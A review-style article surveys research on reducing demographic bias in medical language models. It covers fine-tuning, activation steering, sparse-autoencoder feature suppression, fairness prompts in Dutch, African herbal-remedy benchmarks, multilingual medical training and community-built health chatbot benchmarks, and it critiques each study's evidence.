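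In Ji and colleagues' results, Llama's score for disabled patients fell by 19 points, and Mistral's for low-income patients fell by 17. The gap between Llama's best and worst groups grew from 26 points to 30, although they describe the results as more uniform across all groups.

Accuracy on medical exam questions improved. Llama's error rate fell from 20.6% to 19.3% for patients with no label, and from 22.0% to 20.3% for Black patients. The improvement for unlabeled patients suggests that ordinary practice on the task accounts for some of the gain. Comparing EquityGuard with a model trained the same way but without the contrastive loss would settle this. The figures come from the preprint of a paper that Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) published in *npj Digital Medicine* under the same title.

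### Training on the task instead of on pairs

The most promising recent result comes from a model that had no special fairness training. Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for triage on 245 handbook-style cases and 117,247 generated cases. Each generated case had an urgency level assigned by a nurse. They then audited the fine-tuned model and the original in the same way on children's triage.

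Lines about race or language changed 19% of the original model's ratings but fewer than 5% of the trained model's, and none of those moved by more than one level. Across all the added details, including insurance and time of arrival, the share of ratings that changed fell from 16% to 5%.

A model could get such results by ignoring everything added to the case, so the researchers also added medical facts that should raise urgency. The fine-tuned model responded to these more often than the original did. When told that the child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency of every case, while the original did so in 86%. For severe pain, the figures were 90% and 64%. Perhaps a model that has learned which facts determine urgency relies less on everything else.

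Some problems remained after training. Mentioning a busy night or weekend lowered the urgency of 10.5% of cases, up from 7.1% before training. Mentioning a less deprived neighborhood lowered it in 5.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% for a more deprived one. The training labels came from nurses, so the model could also have learned biases that the nurses share.

The researchers repeated the audit on an outside set of 245 handbook cases and got similar results. The training data also includes 245 handbook cases. If they are the same cases, the second audit is weak evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

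### Finding identity inside a model

A model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in each layer. Researchers can look for the activations that represent a patient's identity by changing some of them and checking the effect on the answer.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, changed the internal signals of OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94% of them women, compared with about 76% of real US patients. The researchers used a technique called activation patching. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the activations at the word "Male" in layer 18, and pasted them over the activations at the end of the disease name in the original request. When they doubled the strength of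 the pasted signal, every invented patient was a man, and the quality of the text hardly changed.

Activations copied from the words "prostate cancer" had the same effect, so the model represents gender even when the text only implies it. Race was harder to control. The relevant activations were in both early and middle layers, and changing up to eleven neighboring layers at once worked best.

They also tested clinical judgment on 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with a female signal than with a male one, and 8.3 points more often with a Black signal than with a White one. Stating the identity in words produced gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points. The results come from one model and varied considerably with the wording of the question.

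Patching shows where a model represents identity, and steering uses that knowledge to change its behavior. A non-medical study, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), shows the usual procedure. The researchers ran thousands of tweets through each model in African American English and in standard English, and averaged the difference between the activations. This gave a direction, *v*, that represents the dialect. While the model ran, they added a multiple of it to the activations, *h*, in four layers:

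*h*′ = *h* + *βv*

Before steering, the models tended to continue African American English text in standard English. Steering improved how well they matched the writer's dialect, by about twice as much as the best alternative did. To make a medical model less sensitive to race, a researcher would try to remove the direction for race instead of adding to it.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses the same technique to test whether a model whose credit decisions look fair still has internal differences between groups that could change those decisions.

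### Suppressing race in clinical tasks

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to remove race from two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from thousands, each ideally standing for one concept.

The researchers looked for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black, using discharge notes of which only 4.3% mentioned race. The best one responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they turned it up, the share of patients the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller version and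 raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations mentioned race, so they would not have warned a doctor that it had influenced the prediction.

The researchers chose the strength that produced the most "yes" answers without degrading the text, so the 51 and 80 points don't measure how strongly the models react to an ordinary mention of race. Because the feature also responds to violence, turning it up may have added more than race to the case.

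Switching the feature off worked fairly well when the models invented patients. The table shows the share of those patients who were Black.

| Condition | Original | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off race-related features hardly worked on realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models real hospital summaries with the patient's race added and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also used the Q-Pain cases. This time they switched off all the race-related features they could find, seven in one model and nine in the other. The racial gap didn't change in three of the five tests and shrank slightly in two.

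The largest gap was for fibroids. Labeling a patient Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 0.51, enough to turn a 50% chance into 62%. Turning the features off lowered the increase to 0.46, which gives 61%. Fibroids are more common in Black women, but the task was to find evidence in the patient's own history. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

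Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is mixed up with medical concepts in longer notes, so removing it completely would also remove medical information. Earlier research makes this plausible. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that models could identify a patient's race from notes even after every explicit sign of it was removed, although human experts couldn't.

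Steering can also worsen biases that an average hides. In *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), a non-medical study of stereotypes about occupations, standard steering often reduced the average bias but increased the bias within each occupation. Opposite biases in different occupations can cancel out in the average, as they can across complaints in a medical audit. Training the adjustments directly to equalize the outcomes worked better.

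### Access, test cases and outcomes

Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned a commercial model through OpenAI's own service, but most hospitals couldn't use contrastive training or steering on the models they buy. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which commercial suppliers rarely give. The medical experiments with these two methods used models of at most 9 billion parameters. A hospital can't simply copy a direction or feature from one model to another, so it would have to repeat the search whenever it changed models.

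The test sets are also small. Poulain and colleagues used ten treatment cases, and the trial-matching data that Ji and colleagues used describe only 183 patients. Tuning a method on its test cases makes the results even less reliable. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which applies steering to clinical classification, compares its method with two older ones whose settings the researchers chose using the test cases. This favors the older methods and makes their scores a poor guide to their performance on new patients.

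Most of the training and testing also relies on explicit labels, such as "Asian woman." A model may learn to ignore these labels and still react to a name, a dialect or the word "noncompliant" in a doctor's note. Training on labels and testing on stigmatizing notes would show whether the training carries over to such notes. Researchers should also check that the model still uses identity when it matters, such as when a patient might be pregnant. The medical facts that Aljohani and colleagues added, such as seizures, don't test this.

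None of these experiments shows that patients would fare better. The answers counted as correct came from exam keys, nurses' ratings or another model. A model can also treat two patients equally by undertreating both. Researchers could run each model on past emergency visits, before and after training, and compare how often it rated cases urgent among the women and the men who later needed intensive care. This would put no patients at risk and would show whether training had corrected dangerous mistakes or only made the answers for women and men more alike.

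## Mitigation outside English and in regional health systems

The experiments with prompts, blinding, training and steering described so far used English text, much of it from American hospitals, journals and exams. A hospital in Utrecht or Dakar can't assume the results will hold there. An instruction to ignore race may work differently in Dutch, and a steering direction found in English notes may not capture the words Brazilian doctors use for race. Much of the work in other languages aims to make models more accurate in a language or better suited to a region, rather than to reduce bias. A model can improve in both ways and still make biased decisions about patients there.

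### A fairness instruction in Dutch

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested fairness instructions in Dutch and English. They gave 70 short requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, mostly about non-medical decisions such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. Only a few were medical, including one about a transplant. Huijzer and Chen varied the person's age, sex and background and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes".

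The most effective instruction was to disregard demographics, act as an unbiased expert and follow a list of steps for reaching a decision. It reduced the gap between the most and least favored groups by about 27% on average across both models and languages, so a ten-point gap would shrink to about seven. Across all the instructions, the gap fell by 15% when the request included the person's background explicitly and by 9% when it included only a name suggesting that background.

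Listing steps seems to have helped here, whereas step-by-step prompts made triage ratings much less stable in *EQUITRIAGE*. An important difference is that Huijzer and Chen allowed only a one-word answer, so the models never wrote out any reasoning. The instruction could also have narrowed the gap just by making the models surer of their answers, since probabilities near 0% or 100% leave little room for a difference.

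Huijzer and Chen also adapted the test to the Netherlands. They replaced American references, changing the "State Department" to the "Ministry of Foreign Affairs", and added Dutch, Turkish and Moroccan people to three American groups. When a Dutch prompt stated the person's background, GPT-4o's probability of "yes" was about 10 points higher for Moroccan people than for Dutch or Turkish people. This figure is rough because it comes from the ten requests on which the model wasn't almost certain of its answer. An auditor who translated the test but kept only the American groups would have missed this difference.

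### Putting the patient's country in the prompt

Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Africa Health Check*, tested whether telling medical models where a patient lives changes how they choose between herbal and Western treatments. They searched English-language research from 2020 to 2024 and collected more than 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries, recording the plant, the part people use and the illness it treats. They kept a remedy only if published studies reported results and safety comparable to those of an established drug.

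In a multiple-choice test, five models chose between two plants and two Western drugs. One question describes a 25-year-old man from Cameroon with malaria and asks for the most appropriate "traditional medicinal herbal plant". The table shows how three of the models answered such questions.

| Model | Right plant | Wrong plant | Either Western drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 49.5% | 48.7% | 1.9% |
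| OpenBioLLM-70B | 48.9% | 37.2% | 13.9% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | 52.4% | 37.8% | 9.9% |

(The other two models have identical results in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

Without the patient and the question, the models picked the right plant 25% to 39% of the time. That version didn't name the illness, so anyone would have had to guess. Nimo and colleagues take the higher accuracy with the full question as evidence that context helps models find the appropriate remedy. But the full question also asked for a plant, which ruled out both drugs. BioMistral chose between the two plants about as well as chance, so it had learned what kind of answer to give but almost nothing about the plants.

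Another version of the test added false notes, such as "popular in North African regions" beside a diabetes drug. OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy rose by 10 points, and Nimo and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant cultural notes influenced its answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt also repeated the instruction to choose a traditional remedy, and the model's choices of Western drugs fell from 14% to 2%.

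### Two scores for a Western default

The evidence that models default to Western treatment comes from a separate fill-in-the-blank test, in which three smaller models compared one herbal remedy with one Western treatment. Nimo and colleagues calculated two scores:

- **Cultural Bias Score:** the share of prompts on which the model finds the Western treatment at least as likely as the herbal one.
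- **Cultural Bias Attribution:** the share of prompts on which the cultural details, such as the country, raise the Western treatment's score at least as much as the herbal one's.

The attribution score is computed by moving in small steps from a prompt without cultural details to the full prompt and adding up how much each word changes the treatment's score. A hypothetical prompt shows how the two scores can differ. The numbers are average log-probabilities per token, so one closer to zero means a more likely answer.

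| | Western treatment | Herbal remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Without cultural details | −0.90 | −1.50 |
| With cultural details | −0.85 | −1.00 |
| Change | +0.05 | +0.50 |

With the details included, the Western treatment is still more likely (−0.85 against −1.00), so this prompt counts as 1 toward the Cultural Bias Score. The details raised the likelihood of the herbal remedy more than that of the Western treatment (0.50 against 0.05), so the prompt counts as 0 toward the attribution score. If 73 of 100 prompts counted as 1, the model's Cultural Bias Score would be 0.73.

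Without added guidance, BioMistral scored about 0.73 and the other two models scored about 0.80. Worked examples in the prompt lowered the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Assigning the model a role lowered BioMistral's score to about 0.63 but strengthened UltraMedical-8B's preference for Western treatment. If the test used one prompt for each of the roughly 130 pairs of country and remedy, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the smaller changes may be noise.

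The attribution results are hard to interpret. The attribution score is defined so that a prompt that brings out local remedies should lower it. In most models, though, the examples raised the attribution score while lowering the Cultural Bias Score, and Nimo and colleagues took this as a sign that good prompts were steering the model toward local remedies.

The Cultural Bias Score also depends on how common the names are in text. "Chloroquine" appears far more often than "Spilanthes oleracea", so a model might assign it a higher probability whoever the patient is. Scoring the same two names after a non-medical sentence would show how much of the preference comes from this difference in frequency.

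### Local remedies and effective ones

A model can choose the local remedy and still give poor care. In the Cameroon question, the only Western malaria drug offered is chloroquine, and the deadliest malaria parasite has long been resistant to it across most of Africa. The standard treatment, a drug combination based on artemisinin, isn't among the options, so the man would go without standard care whether the model chose the herb or chloroquine.

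Nimo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including only remedies with comparable results. They acknowledge that the two treatments may not be equivalent in every case, and that their scores don't measure harm to patients. The risk also depends on the illness, since delaying effective treatment for malaria can be fatal, while preferring aloe vera for a minor skin complaint could be harmless.

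A model still needs to know about herbal medicine, because Nimo and colleagues report that about 80% of people in Africa rely on it for primary care. If a patient in Nigeria says she is taking bitter leaf for a fever, a good model would recognize the plant, ask what else she is taking and recommend a malaria test. An evaluation could score those steps without treating either herbal or conventional medicine as the correct choice.

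### Training models in more languages

Prompts can't do much for a model that handles the patient's language poorly. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning instead. Its dataset, GlobMed, contains more than 800,000 entries in 20 languages, including seven with relatively little text to train on, such as Swahili, Wolof and Zulu. The team started with about 46,000 existing medical questions and reasoning tasks. A language model translated each one, reviewed the translation and revised it.

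They trained four open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on questions and correct answers in 12 of the languages. For two of the models, they also used explanations from a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, which explained each question three times. They favored questions where it reached the right answer by similar reasoning each time, and used another model to check the logic. They then translated the explanations, assigning each to a language at random so that no language received most of them.

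Average accuracy rose from 39–48% before training to 54–66% after. The advertised gain of nearly 40% is relative to the starting scores, and the absolute gain is 15 to 18 percentage points. The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, on a test of whether one medical statement follows from another and on US licensing questions.

| Language | Medical statements: before → after | Licensing questions: before → after |
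|---|---|---|
| English | 77% → 90% | 72% → 67% |
| Spanish | 71% → 89% | 61% → 64% |
| Swahili | 27% → 79% | 21% → 47% |
| Yoruba | 25% → 70% | 22% → 43% |
| Zulu | 20% → 68% | 10% → 45% |
| Wolof | 13% → 64% | 9% → 47% |

The gap between English and Wolof on the medical statements shrank from 64 points to 27, which is still large. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to give a usable answer, because the starting score of 13% is well below chance. The training data also included the same kind of task.

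Training also lowered accuracy, by 5 points on the licensing questions in English and from 75% to 64% in Spanish on a set of Spanish health exams.

It is unclear whether general medical training helps models in African languages. *HealMed* found that MedGemma 27B did worse in Zulu than the model it was built from, but Yang and colleagues found that it did better in all 12 languages they tested, including Zulu. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so running both tests with the same settings could help explain why their results differ.

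### Why accuracy doesn't show equal treatment

GlobMed's results compare languages, so they don't show whether a model is fair to different groups of patients. Suppose a model answers half of Swahili questions correctly, whether the patient is a man or a woman. After training, it answers 90% correctly for men and 70% for women. Accuracy has improved for both groups, from 50% to 80% on average, but there is now a 20-point gap between them. Researchers would need paired vignettes in Swahili, identical except for the patient's gender, to find this gap.

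A patient's language can also affect care when the model reads only English text. A nurse in Boston writes the chart in English even if the patient speaks Wolof, and the chart may say that the patient needs an interpreter. Aljohani and colleagues found that this detail changed one small model's urgency ratings. Training that model on Wolof wouldn't remove the effect, because the note about the interpreter is in English.

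The source of the questions also matters. A model trained on American licensing questions translated into Wolof learns the medicine tested on American exams, but not which drugs a clinic in Senegal has in stock. Yang and colleagues say future work should consider regional diseases and social conditions as well as language.

### Local guidelines and translation into English

A hospital can give a model local knowledge without retraining it by including the relevant guideline in the prompt. Some systems do this automatically by searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches. In the neuroradiology study by Bazerbachi and colleagues, models followed foreign guidelines more often when given the full text than when they had to find it by web search. A hospital might therefore do better to choose the documents itself, as long as a local guideline exists and someone keeps it up to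 date.

A clear guideline might also reduce demographic bias by leaving fewer cases borderline. This is a guess, but running paired vignettes with and without the guideline would test it.

Another way to reduce language gaps is to translate the patient's message into English before the model answers. In the Arabic exam study by Abouzahir and colleagues, all six models did better on machine translations than on the original questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved only slightly, so translation may not be worthwhile with a strong model. Exam questions in standard Arabic are also easier to translate than a worried parent's message in dialect.

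Translation can introduce a new bias. Swahili doesn't distinguish "he" from "she", so a program translating into English often has to choose. If it guesses the patient's sex from the complaint, a biased clinical model could rate the case differently because of that guess. Telling the translation program to write "the patient", or giving it the sex on the patient's record, would prevent the guess.

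### What communities asked for

Researchers also need to know what people in a region want from a health chatbot. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) asked five Indian civil-society organizations that work in health about this, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The organizations wanted a chatbot that asks for missing details before it advises, uses familiar language, handles dialects, takes the patient's family into account and directs people to nearby care.

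They disagreed on some points. One preferred a reassuring answer, even if slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers tended to like short answers, and patients and caregivers liked longer ones.

After these conversations, the researchers dropped their plan to collect questions with ideal answers, because the organizations had little time and many of the questions had no single right answer. Instead, 15 paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 questions on topics from the interviews. Then 23 native speakers rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The organizations had also wanted a chatbot to ask for missing details, but the test left this out because it allowed only one reply to each question.

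The questions are very different from exam questions. One is whether papaya leaves cure dengue. In another, older women in the family want a newborn breastfed immediately, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. International guidance usually favors starting within an hour, so a model that assumed the doctors were right would give poor advice.

The human ratings correlated only weakly with those of the two AI judges (about 0.13), while the AI judges' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.40. Hamna and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't replace people here. That seems right, but some of the mismatch may come from people disagreeing with one another. The raters also said that accuracy was hard to judge, and they weren't acting as medical experts, so a clinician would still need to check for answers that sound helpful but are wrong.

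The question writers were 19 to 36 years old, nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so their questions might differ from those an older farmer would ask.

*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes eight workshops in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in Britain. The 108 participants included patients, health workers and AI specialists. They made up stories about simple drawings of people talking about health, which let them use their own experiences without revealing them. They then tried a chatbot that played one of their characters.

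Professionals in Córdoba didn't want a chatbot to diagnose or prescribe. A participant in Huancayo wanted access through WhatsApp, which works on a weak connection. Others wanted first-aid instructions in a calm, kind tone until help arrived. In response to a pilot workshop in London, Peters and colleagues added more pictures for people who read less easily and replaced "chatbot" with "virtual assistant". These changes improved the workshops, but the project didn't build a new chatbot or test one for bias.

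The stories do suggest what a bias test should include. A participant in Lima said that clinics often refuse to see older people who come alone, and that staff ask where their children are. An auditor there could vary whether an older patient in a test case arrives alone or with a daughter, which few people designing a test in Boston would think to do.

### Obstacles to moving a remedy

American racial categories and lists of names are a poor guide to discrimination elsewhere. The name Keisha may suggest a Black woman to a model reading an American chart, but an audit in India would need names that signal caste or religion. Huijzer and Chen asked GPT-4o for typical names for each of their groups. This is quick, but the model may produce stereotypical names, so local people should check what each name suggests to them.

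Blinding is harder in many languages because words other than names and pronouns also reveal the patient's sex. In French, "la patiente est arrivée essoufflée" (the patient arrived short of breath) becomes "le patient est arrivé essoufflé" for a man, and every word changes except "est". Putting everything in the masculine, the usual French default, would make every patient look male. Guerra-Adames and colleagues used a language model to swap the patient's sex in French triage notes, and a similar program could rewrite notes to hide it, with phrases such as "arrivée avec essoufflement" (arrival with breathlessness). Clinicians would have to check that the rewritten notes kept the medical facts.

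Training-based remedies need data, and most of the world has contributed very little. Peters and colleagues cite an audit of AI datasets that found organizations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2% of the material. Privacy restrictions make the shortage worse. Yang and colleagues can't release their trained models because the training data included restricted material derived from patient records, so a clinic in Dakar, for example, can't download the model trained on Wolof.

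Local reviewers are scarce too. For GlobMed, medical experts rated sample translations in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Wolof or Zulu. The medical dictionary that guided the translations covered none of the African languages, although translations into those languages probably needed it most.

The right treatment may also be unavailable or cost too much. Recommending a CT scan is of little use to a clinic without a scanner, but a model that stops mentioning scans to poor patients is biased. The hospital can give the model a price list of its available tests and drugs, and ask for both the best treatment overall and the best one available there. An auditor can then test the model on two patients at the same clinic who differ only in income. If a scan is medically necessary, both plans should list it as necessary and include where the patient can get one.
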